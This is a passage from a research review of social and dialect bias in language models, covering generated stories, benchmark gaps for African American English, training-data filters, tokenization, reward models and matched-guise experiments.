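The sample was small and uneven, with 38 stories from ChatGPT and 14 from Llama, and the study reports how common its themes were with words such as "most" rather than numbers. The prompts also named the character's race, which may have led the models to write about race. A simpler measure supports part of the result. *The Effect of Group Status on the Variability of Group Representations* (2024) measured how similar ChatGPT's texts about each group were to one another. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans, and texts about women were slightly more alike than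 those about men.

More recent chatbots may follow similar patterns. In an opinion article, *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) describe giving 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The chatbots tended to give male characters plans and ambitions, and female characters emotions, relationships and people to care for.

Using several readers makes an interpretation less dependent on one person. In *Can Large Language Models Support Critical Discourse Analysis?*, Cristiano and Giovannetti (2026) had three people answer eight fixed questions about each of 30 newspaper opinion articles on the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, then negotiate an agreed set of answers. Two language models that answered the same questions did well on the articles' overall themes but struggled with details such as euphemism, so analysts who leave close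 reading to a model could miss the features that matter most to them. Readers who follow fixed questions are also less likely to notice something that nobody thought to ask about.

### Counting who appears, and in what role

For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023. Their prompts did not name any race, gender or sexuality. The stories covered 50 situations at school, at work and in personal relationships, with two prompts for each. One prompt was neutral about power, such as a story about an American student who excels in science. The other gave one character more power than another, such as "an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class".

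They inferred gender from pronouns and titles, and race from first names. In their reference data, 72.3% of people called Maria were Latino, so each Maria counted as 0.723 of a Latino character. To measure *omission*, they used the neutral prompts and calculated

R_rep = p(group) / p*(group),

where p is the group's share of the characters and p* is its share of the US population, in most cases according to the census. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares match. White characters had median ratios of 1.25 to 1.34, depending on the type of situation. The medians for other racial groups ran from 0.66 down to 0.22, the figure for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent in stories about work. Women appeared slightly more often than in the population, at 1.07, while non-binary characters had a ratio of 0.10.

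Part of the explanation may be that models repeat common choices. In the 75,000 neutral stories about students, the name Sarah appeared 11,699 times. In a country with a white majority, a model that keeps choosing likely names will mostly choose names that are common among white people. This could make minority names rare even if the model doesn't associate those groups with anything unfavourable.

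It would not explain who gets which role. Shieh and colleagues measured *subordination* by comparing the two roles in the prompts about power:

R_sub = p(group | subordinate) / p(group | dominant).

If 30% of struggling students and 10% of star students had Latino names, the ratio would be 3. Values above 1 mean that a group appears more often in the weaker role. The counts for individual names in the school stories show the pattern most clearly:

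| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling ÷ star |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.5 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.6 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 | no finite value |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 | 0.002 |

Amari, a name most common among Black Americans, is an exception that only PaLM 2 produced. The results also depended on the combination of gender and race. Asian women were the struggling student 0.45 times as often as the star student, but at work they were in the disadvantaged role 3.75 times as often as the advantaged one. Asian men were the struggling student 7.70 times as often as the star student and had no clear disadvantage at work.

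Shieh and colleagues also report that minority characters were up to thousands of times more likely to be in the weaker role. These figures come from a variant of the ratio that counts only names whose racial likelihood exceeds a threshold, repeats the calculation for every threshold from 1% to 100%, and takes the median. The largest value was about 1,309, for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's school stories. Such ratios are very sensitive to small changes in the counts because their denominators are close to zero. If Juan had been the star student 24 times instead of 12, his ratio would have halved. The direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. Minority characters appeared more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations of model, situation, race and gender, while white characters did so in 1 of 30.

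The wording of the prompts may have contributed. In the examples the study prints, "American" describes only the character with more power, which could lead a model to make the other one foreign. PaLM 2, for instance, had John, an American software developer, mentor "his new Indian employee, Priya". Researchers could test this by describing the character with less power as American instead. If the word is responsible, the result still matters, because it would mean that calling a character "American" makes the models more likely to choose a name like John.

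To study *stereotyping*, the researchers read sample stories and coded recurring themes. In one story by Claude 2.0, John tutors Maria in Spanish, even though it is her first language and she has just moved from Mexico. In 12 of the 13 stories with an Inuit character, that character was a sick patient. In 18 of the 19 stories where Native Americans had the dominant role, they taught a traditional hobby such as making dreamcatchers. Reading and counting worked well together here because the researchers could notice a pattern by reading and then check how common it was.

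Counting on this scale shows that the patterns recur across many outputs, but it covers only the categories the researchers chose. They did not measure class or religion, for example. First names are a rough guide to race, and the models are three years old.

The comparison with the census is a larger problem. Shieh and colleagues conclude that models amplify bias instead of reflecting reality, which is true relative to the population. But models learn from writing, and American fiction may have left out the same groups to a similar or greater degree. Only a comparison with what people write can show whether a model has added to the bias of its source.

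### Giving people and models the same task

When asked to describe imagined people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used racial stereotypes at higher rates than human writers given the same prompts. More recently, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, gave six models the opening "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving" and had them finish the story in up to three sentences. They varied the animal, the setting and the sampling temperature, and collected 23,800 stories. The researchers used software to link each pronoun to its character and checked its accuracy on 200 stories they had labelled by hand.

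The models made 2.2% of the animals female and 40.6% male, and referred to the rest as "it" or used no pronoun. Finkley and colleagues compared the models' stories with 1,327 that readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism site, had written from almost the same prompt. The readers made 13.4% of the animals female.

That comparison mixes different settings, however. All the human stories took place at the river, while three-quarters of the models' stories were set on a farm, in a kitchen or in a shop. The river stories alone give a fairer result:

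| Stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Male share of gendered animals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Models, all settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
| Models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 92% |
| People, river only | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

On the matched task, the models wrote fewer male animals than people did, which weakens the claim by Finkley and colleagues that neutrality increases the presence of male characters. The comparison still shows a loss of female characters, because people wrote almost five times as many female animals as the models did. Among animals with a gender, 75% were male in people's writing and 92% in the models'. By that measure, the models amplified the human habit of making animals male.

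The human writers in the sample were volunteers with a chance of winning merchandise, and they may not write like children's authors. Published books have their own bias. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an earlier survey by Melanie Walsh, one of the researchers, of 300 popular children's books. Most of the common animals were usually male, and a frog or a wolf was "he" more than 90% of the time, but cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female.

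The models differed so much that web text alone is unlikely to explain the result. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, compared with 40.2% for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Olmo 3 made only 11.5% male and left 85.3% without a gender. Mistral Medium wrote nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Walsh told UW News that companies may be using neutral wording to avoid gender bias, but outsiders can only guess because most of the models are proprietary. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could search it for the source of the neutral animals.

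If Walsh is right, an attempt to be fair has removed female characters more thoroughly than male ones. Similarly, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund found in *We Don't Talk About That* that models writing stories in Swedish and English often treated dominant identities as the default, and sometimes treated discussing identity as inappropriate. Avoiding the subject leaves existing assumptions in place. How far that applies to a bear called "it" depends on what readers imagine, which the animal study did not measure.

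### The voice of the assistant

An assistant's manner also expresses a social relationship. When Apple introduced Siri in 2011, it had a female voice in the United States and a male one in Britain. Amazon gave Alexa a female voice in 2014. Siri replied to one sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could". In 2019 the UN agency UNESCO criticised such designs for presenting women as obliging helpers who put up with abuse. In 2021 Apple stopped making the female voice the American default and had users choose a voice instead.

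Written assistants have no audible gender, but their wording can still combine deference with authority. Suppose a tenant with a broken boiler asks for advice and an assistant replies, "You're right to be concerned. Standard practice is to give the landlord a month. I'm happy to help you draft a polite reminder." The first and last sentences defer to the tenant. The middle one has no "I think" and no source, and "standard practice" leaves unclear whose practice it is. It sounds neutral but favours the landlord, and the friendly sentences around it may make the tenant less likely to question it.

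GPT-3 used this tone in an answer about men's intelligence. It first said there was "no definitive answer", then added that "some experts believe" men are more intelligent on average. The cautious opening made the claim seem more considered.

Praise can have a similar effect. Edgar and Hall (2025), in *Decoding the Black Box*, used about 30 prompts to discuss the Black American poet Maya Angelou with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. All three described her work in terms such as "profound" and "powerful", and often returned to resilience and the universal human experience. The models also discussed the poems' politics, including civil rights and racism, but Edgar and Hall argue that the language of universality softened poems meant to challenge readers.

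The effect was easiest to see in responses to requests for new versions. ChatGPT changed Angelou's "distant destiny" to "future with courage", which it called "less specific and more relatable". Claude at first refused to adapt "Still I Rise", saying the poem's power came from Black experience, then agreed to write a companion poem for another audience. A few conversations about one poet cannot show whether the models treat Black writers differently, since they may praise every famous poet in the same way. A simple test would be to give them the same prompts about Robert Frost.

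## Audits of training text, filters and ratings

Researchers can give a model the same mathematics problems in Standard American English (SAE) and in African American English (AAE) and count how often it succeeds. Because the problems have right answers, the results are less open to dispute than interpretations of a story's wording. Models succeed less often in AAE. Researchers audit training text, filters and ratings to find the stage of development at which this gap arises.

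### The same problems in two varieties

*Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReDial, a benchmark of 1,216 pairs of problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. Thirteen AAE speakers rewrote problems from existing tests in natural-sounding AAE, keeping every number and condition. They checked each other's wording, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information had changed.

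The models averaged 59.7% in SAE and 52.9% in AAE. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four-fifths of the answers it lost were on planning problems, which ask how long a set of tasks takes when some can run at the same time. The gap shrank to about four points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%.

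Unfamiliar wording explains part of this. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, as if it were choosing among that number of equally likely tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a perplexity of 9.4 on the SAE problems and 17.5 on the AAE ones. Lin and colleagues then added typing errors to the SAE problems until they were harder to predict than the AAE versions, but the larger models still solved more of the misspelt problems than of the AAE ones.

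Some errors were misunderstandings. In one programming problem, the phrase "you gon' write a python function" was followed by the function's name, and GPT-4o read the sentence as a general statement instead of an instruction to use that name. Some of the AAE rewrites may also be vaguer to people than the SAE originals. One changed "encode the answer" to "wrap it up". The study has no scores for human readers, so its results do not distinguish the models' weakness in AAE from a loss of precision in the rewriting.

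In August 2026 Yang rebuilt the benchmark, corrected errors in it and tested eight models, including GPT-5.5. All eight did worse in AAE than in SAE, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points when they reasoned step by step. GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% in SAE and 88.0% in AAE, so it gave about a third more wrong answers in AAE.

### Which pages reach the model

AAE is rare in the text that models learn from. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 public collections of training text with a program that estimates how closely a document resembles the language of African Americans. The program identified between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE, with the highest share in a very lightly filtered collection. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009%, or about one page in 110,000. The Allen Institute's first Olmo model learned from a collection with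 0.12% AAE, while the main collection for the second had about 0.02%. Stricter filtering could explain the drop, but so could a change of sources.

These figures are rough. When three AAE speakers read a sample of the documents, they found features of AAE in fewer than half. The share was lowest, at 23%, among documents the program rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of those documents were lists of search terms containing the names of rappers such as Lil Wayne. The program was trained on tweets, and it can also miss AAE passages inside longer SAE pages.

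Deas and colleagues compare the shares with the US population, which is a poor baseline because many AAE speakers write SAE in public and English web pages come from many countries. Comparing the text developers keep with the text they discard is more informative. This is possible for C4, the widely used collection whose list of about 400 "bad" words removed pages containing "twink". Before filtering with the list, C4 had 395 million documents, of which the program identified 447,032 as AAE. Afterwards it had 365 million, including 280,604 identified as AAE. The list therefore removed 37% of the AAE documents and about 8% of all documents.

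Song lyrics may account for some of that difference, since they often contain swear words. Nearly 15% of the AAE documents in the unfiltered C4 shared long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. But the filter also made sentences without "is", such as "he running", far less prominent. They had been the most common AAE feature before filtering.

The three readers judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features in the filtered C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not look as if a person had written them. Others came from companies' social media accounts, one of which told customers to "ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on such texts could learn to produce a caricature of AAE while learning little about how people use it.

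#### Quality and toxicity filters

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which used books, Wikipedia articles and pages linked to by Reddit users as examples of good writing. They used the filter to score 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher.

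Each of these effects was modest. A school's average score was one percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high. Subject matter made a much bigger difference, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news sites, so it was not selecting for truth. A formal article about national politics would score well wherever its author lived, and students in wealthy districts may write more such articles.

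Developers have since added other methods. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which an existing language model rates pages against a written definition of quality. The ratings depend on the wording of the definition and on what the model's earlier training led it to rate highly.

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters, including some of this kind, on web pages that their program had identified as AAE or SAE. Thirteen of the filters gave AAE pages lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions were trained on Wikipedia, although few Wikipedia articles contain AAE, so a filter's training examples do not predict in any simple way how it will score AAE. The pages were not matched for topic, and the AAE pages were about a third shorter, which may have lowered their scores, since Gururangan and colleagues found that longer articles scored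 higher. The audit also compared only average scores, which do not show how many pages a developer would discard at a particular cut-off.

Toxicity filters were among the 13. To build one, developers ask people to label posts as toxic or harmless, then train a classifier to predict the labels. If the labellers find AAE offensive, the classifier learns to give it high toxicity scores. Gururangan and colleagues cite research by Maarten Sap and others on Perspective, a widely used detector of hate speech. Its scores agreed with the ratings of conservative, white and female annotators, who tended to see AAE as more toxic. When such a classifier is used to filter training text, it can exclude a post, and the post's author has no way of finding out.

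Filters can also remove writing about a group, whatever language variety it is written in. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. Of these sentences, C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The sample excludes sentences that no filter flagged, so these percentages do not measure how likely a filter is to remove a sentence about transgender people.

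Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The researchers chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure would probably differ for filtered text in general. Still, some of the flags were clearly mistakes. For example, one toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it.

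Crawlers find almost no text in many languages, so those languages are nearly absent from the data before filtering begins. Khanna and Li estimate that 27% of the world's languages rank above the median for strength in daily life but below it online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a much smaller presence on the sites that supply training text than Icelandic, which has about 320,000.

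### Cutting words into pieces

The text left after filtering goes to the tokenizer. *Fertility* is the number of tokens in a text divided by its number of words. If "They are building houses" becomes four tokens, one for each word, its fertility is 1. In "They be buildin' houses", the tokenizer may split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. The sentence then has six tokens for four words, so its fertility is 1.5.

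Extra tokens cost money because many companies charge by the token. They also use up the limited amount of text that a model can consider at once. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) calls this a "tokenization tax" on speakers of non-standard varieties and smaller languages. In one example, a tokenizer cuts the English word "tokenization" into two meaningful parts, "token" and "ization". It cuts the Irish equivalent, "ionchomharthú", into five, sometimes between letters that together stand for one sound.

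The measured difference between AAE and SAE is much smaller than in the example about houses. On paired tweets, Yang found that AAE took an average of seven more tokens per hundred words. Dialect may not account for all of this difference. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises this set of tweets because the people who wrote the SAE versions had instructions to change vocabulary and formality too. In a separate set of sentences that a program had converted by rule, Indian and Singaporean English took fewer tokens than SAE. Yang notes that the varieties with more tokens belong to groups with lower incomes in the United States, but a pattern across so few varieties could easily be a coincidence.

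To test whether these cuts cause the accuracy gap, Yang gave nine models the ReDial problems as single characters, so that both "building" and "buildin'" reached the models letter by letter. The models were otherwise unchanged. If the cuts caused the gap, it should have narrowed. It narrowed in four models and widened in five, with no clear change overall.

The way the tokenizer splits a question is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for a wrong answer. The tokenizer may still have caused problems during training, because all nine models learned from ordinary tokens. Settling that would require a model trained on single characters from the start.

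### What a model learns from each page

For each document in pre-training, the software works out how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect the cost of predicting that document. The full list of these values is called the *gradient*, and it determines how the numbers change. Researchers often compare two gradients, g₁ and g₂, by calculating

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖).

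The result is 1 if both documents push the model in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Two versions of one problem contain the same information, so one might expect them to change a model in more similar ways than two different problems would. Yang calculated the gradients for nine base models and found the reverse:

| What the SAE problem was compared with | Average similarity |
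|---|---:|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem in alternating capitals | 0.29 |

At this level, the form of a text matters more than its content. What a model learns from an SAE page carries over only partly to the same content in AAE. This puts AAE at a disadvantage because so few pages are written in it. The similarity is still well above zero, so training on one version would usually make the other somewhat easier to predict. AAE was also harder to predict throughout. Its average loss per token was 0.56 higher, as it would be if the model gave each correct token 57% of the probability it gave in SAE.

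The comparison is limited because the different SAE problems came from the same benchmark and share its formats, which probably makes their gradients more alike than those of two random web pages. Yang also measured models that had finished pre-training and did not train any, so the figures do not show when the difference arose.

The gradients do not explain the wrong answers. Deleting 15% of the characters changed the gradient about as much as switching to AAE did, but in Yang's tests AAE lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while typing errors and translations lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Something about AAE causes mistakes that scrambled spelling does not, as Lin and colleagues had also found.

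### Ratings and the people who give them

Bias in a reward model's scores can influence everything an assistant writes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on questions that each had a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert the questions and answers into African American English (AAE), then checked how often each model still gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

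The mistakes could affect safety. Given a request in SAE for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that supplied a number. But it scored the answer with the number higher when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and both answers were in AAE.

All 17 models also scored the AAE answers lower than the same answers in SAE. But the rules produce some odd sentences. AAE speakers had rated one set of them only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised text that nobody would write. With pairs written by people, six models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two had no clear preference. That test also has problems, because the texts came without questions and mostly from the set of tweets whose rewriters had also changed the formality.

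The reward models scored answers in SAE higher than answers in AAE, even when the question was in AAE. Training on such scores would steer conversations towards SAE. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that wrote in AAE less trustworthy than one that wrote in SAE. Wanting to be understood in one's own variety is different from wanting answers in it, and a developer cannot tell from a single score which a user wants.

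In a later experiment with ten reward models, Yang found no consistent preference for either dialect. Yang kept the answer the same and changed only the question between SAE and AAE. Scores were higher after SAE questions for programming and after AAE questions for logic and planning, but all the differences were small. Yang also had the models score single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the AAE texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate". Neither is a sensible answer, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would score a real conversation.

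The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Developers train reward models to compare answers to the same question. If every answer to an AAE question scored half a point lower, neither the ranking of those answers nor the comparisons used in training would change. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test compares answers to one question, so it is closer to what happens in post-training. The test still needs to be repeated with questions and answers written by AAE speakers.

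The raters are typically crowd workers who see two answers and choose one. That single choice has to cover accuracy, safety and tone, so a rater who rejects an answer because it is wrong leaves the same record as one who rejects it because of its grammar. Different instructions would reveal more about the raters' reasons. Stranisci and colleagues asked their students whether to remove a sentence, rather than whether it was toxic, and what harm could follow from keeping or removing it. One student wrote that removing the sentence on warts would deprive people with the condition of health information.

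Developers publish so little about their raters that it is hard to know how many speak AAE. Researchers may also have limited control over recruitment. Lin and colleagues hired their AAE writers through a contractor and acknowledge that they could not fully oversee its recruitment. Khanna and Li point to earlier research on exploitative conditions in this kind of work. Raters who depend on the work have reason to choose the answer that the instructions seem to favour, even if they would speak differently at home. A reward model trained on those choices can then learn a preference for SAE that the raters do not share.

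### From skewed text to skewed answers

The evidence about training text and the evidence about wrong answers mostly come from different models. GPT-4o had one of the largest gaps on ReDial, but OpenAI has not released the model's training text, and Deas and colleagues could not examine Meta's text for Llama 3 either. They did examine public collections that imitate commercial ones. This makes it plausible, but does not establish, that the commercial collections contain similar shares of AAE. Companies may also buy or commission text that no public collection contains.

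Even with full access to the training text, finding little AAE in it would not prove that the shortage caused the wrong answers. Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models on carefully selected, textbook-like material, which probably contains very little AAE. Their gaps on ReDial ranged from 4.6 to 10.9 points, similar to those of models trained on broader text. GPT-o1's small gap suggests that later training can make up for some of what pre-training lacked, although OpenAI may also have changed other things.

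A few experiments provide better evidence by changing the training text. Gururangan and colleagues cite one by Leo Gao in which applying GPT-3's quality filter strictly made models perform worse on standard tests. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and others, which found that filtering out words associated with a group can make a model work less well for that group. Researchers could use C4 to test directly how a word list affects a model's handling of AAE, since versions with and without the filtered pages are both public. They could train the same small model on each version and compare how well the two predict transcripts of everyday conversation in AAE.

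## Experiments that change only how a person writes or speaks

A model can correctly understand a message written in African American English (AAE) and still rate its writer as less intelligent or less employable. Researchers measure this with matched guise experiments, which change only the dialect, accent or phrasing of a message.

### From recorded voices to word probabilities

The method dates from 1960, when the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues in Montreal had bilingual speakers record the same passage in English and in French. Listeners rated the personality behind each voice without knowing they were hearing the same people twice. Both English-speaking and French-speaking listeners rated the English recordings higher on traits such as intelligence. The French speakers' ratings fit Bourdieu's view that people accept a hierarchy even when their own speech ranks low in it.

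Researchers later tested the idea outside the laboratory. *Linguistic Profiling across International Geopolitical Landscapes* describes how US fair-housing campaigners, who had sent people to view properties in person, began to test landlords by telephone as well. In an experiment from the late 1990s, callers used Standard American English (SAE), AAE and Chicano English, a variety that many Mexican Americans speak, to ask about advertised flats. Callers who sounded Black or Chicano got fewer appointments in mostly white areas. The linguist John Baugh named this kind of discrimination *linguistic profiling*. In a 2022 experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, people heard a Black speaker give an alibi and judged the speaker more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE.

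Hofmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models, with written text in place of voices and word probabilities in place of ratings. For a trait word x, a prompt v and n pairs of texts, they calculated

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | v(aᵢ)) / p(x | v(sᵢ)) ],

where aᵢ is the AAE version of text i, sᵢ is the SAE version, and p is the probability the model gives to x after a prompt containing that text. A positive score means that the model associates the word more with AAE. Here is the calculation for the word "lazy", with invented numbers:

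| Pair | "lazy" after AAE | "lazy" after SAE | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4% | 2% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 3% | 2% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The average of the last column is about 0.14, so "lazy" is typically about 14% more probable after the AAE version. The logarithm makes the doubling in the first pair and the halving in the third cancel out. The ratio also removes the effect of how common a word is, since a rare word is rare after both versions.

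For unpaired texts, Hofmann and colleagues added up the probabilities for each variety before taking the log of the ratio. With the same numbers, this gives log(8/6), or 0.29, which is higher because texts with high probabilities count for more.

### Traits, jobs and trials

The study tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on two sets of texts. One set paired 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, so that only the wording differed. The other contained AAE and SAE tweets with unrelated content, which is closer to real use because people who write in different varieties also tend to write about different things. The two sets gave similar results, and the main figures combine them.

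The trait words came from American studies known as the Princeton Trilogy. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, researchers gave people a list of adjectives and asked them to pick the five that best described a racial or national group. Other researchers repeated the exercise in 2012. Hofmann and colleagues ranked the same adjectives by their association with tweets in AAE. For the overt comparison, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "white".

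| Source | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-3.5, race named | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
| GPT-3.5, AAE text | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, race named | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, AAE text | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

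Where the researchers could calculate agreement, the models' adjectives for AAE text agreed most with people's answers from 1933 and least with those from 2012. The peer-reviewed version, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), describes the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers as more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans that experiments had recorded.

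That comparison is uneven because the people in the Princeton studies described a group by name, while the models described the writers of particular tweets. A fairer test would have people rate the same tweets, and the alibi experiment suggests that they too would rate the AAE writers lower. The results are good evidence that these models reproduced a familiar prejudice, but weaker evidence that they exceeded it. The ranking is also relative, so "lazy" comes first for GPT-3.5 because it separates AAE from SAE most sharply, not because GPT-3.5 would necessarily apply the word to most AAE writers.

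The researchers then replaced the adjectives with 84 occupations. The average score was −0.046, so a job title was typically 4% to 5% less probable after AAE text. The shift was small on average but varied by job. "Psychologist", "professor" and "economist" were among the jobs the models associated most with SAE, and "cook", "soldier" and "guard" were among those most associated with AAE. Jobs with a stronger link to AAE had lower prestige in an American survey. For GPT-3.5 alone, this relationship was not statistically significant, partly because that model associated AAE so strongly with music and entertainment.

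In the last part of the study, the models acted as judges. The prompt described a trial in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, taken from the tweets. The models convicted in 68.7% of the AAE cases and 62.1% of the SAE cases. When the prompt described the defendant as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of the AAE cases and 22.8% of the SAE cases.

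### Is it the dialect?

A model could rate the AAE tweets lower because the writing is casual, not because of the dialect. To check, Hofmann and colleagues tested eight features of AAE one at a time, including "be" for regular events, "finna" for the near future, and "-in" for "-ing". For each feature, they measured how much more the model associated it with the adjectives people had chosen in 1933 than with the other adjectives. All eight raised the association, though by very different amounts, and texts with more features produced stronger stereotypes. Casualness alone is unlikely to explain these results because, although many people write "feelin" casually, habitual "be" is a rule of AAE grammar that casual SAE does not have.

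Unfamiliar spelling is another possible explanation, and Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested it directly in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They took 350 Wikipedia articles in seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. GPT-4o translated the articles into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. The researchers then showed ten models the two versions as the work of "Writer A" and "Writer B" and had them assign ten adjectives to the writers. Half the adjectives were stereotypes of dialect speakers and half were their opposites.

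Their score adds the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that are stereotypical to the share of the standard writer's that are the opposite, then subtracts 1. If a model assigns each writer five adjectives, and four of the dialect writer's mean "uneducated" while four of the standard writer's mean "educated", the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A score of 0 means there is no consistent pattern. For education, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0, the maximum.

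To test the spelling explanation, the researchers replaced the dialect text with standard German and scrambled about half the words by changing letters or inserting, deleting and swapping words. The models showed more bias against the dialect than against the scrambled text on almost every trait. This agrees with the accuracy tests, in which AAE caused mistakes that typing errors did not. Scores were nearly the same for biography and geography articles.

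Some of the associations are more defensible than others. Dialect speakers in Germany do live more often in rural areas, so a model that guesses "rural" is making a reasonable inference. "Uneducated" is a worse guess here than it would be for casual speech, because German dialects are mainly spoken, and someone who writes an encyclopedia article in one is probably literate. The models also departed from people's views on one trait, friendliness. In surveys, Germans consider some dialects friendlier than the standard, but the models more often assigned "unfriendly" to the dialect writer.

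The German results show that models can penalise a dialect whose speakers are not a racial minority. In the American comparison, AAE differs from SAE in both the race it suggests and its prestige, so either could explain a low rating.

Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University designed an experiment that helps separate the two. Their paper, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, won a best paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in October 2026. The title refers to the biblical story of guards at the Jordan who identified their enemies by how they pronounced "shibboleth". According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with the same meaning in SAE, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They tested ten *open-weight*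 models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and produced more than half a million scores.

Nigerian Standard English is the variety used in Nigerian schools and government, while Nigerian Pidgin is widely spoken but has much less official prestige. Speakers of both are overwhelmingly Black. If models react mainly to prestige, they should treat Nigerian Standard English much like Standard American English (SAE) and rate Pidgin well below both. If they react mainly to race, both Nigerian varieties should score below SAE. Comparing only African American English and SAE cannot distinguish these possibilities.

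The separation is imperfect. Nigerian Standard English is close to British English in writing, so a model may not connect it with Black writers, and a favourable rating would then reveal little about race. Pidgin differs from SAE far more in grammar and vocabulary, so a low rating could reflect unfamiliarity as well as low prestige. The scrambled-text test from the German study would help distinguish the two.

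The experiment also varied how close the model's decision would bring the writer to other people, by asking about the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. The researchers measured the probability of words such as "reliable" and "shady". Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that housing suited the purpose because researchers have thoroughly documented human discrimination there. Dalhousie News reports that the models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

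### Naming the group

In Hofmann and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives when the prompt named Black people and only negative ones when it contained AAE. To find out how training with human feedback contributed to this difference, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI trained without it. They averaged people's ratings of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

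| | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| AAE text | −1.15 | −1.03 |

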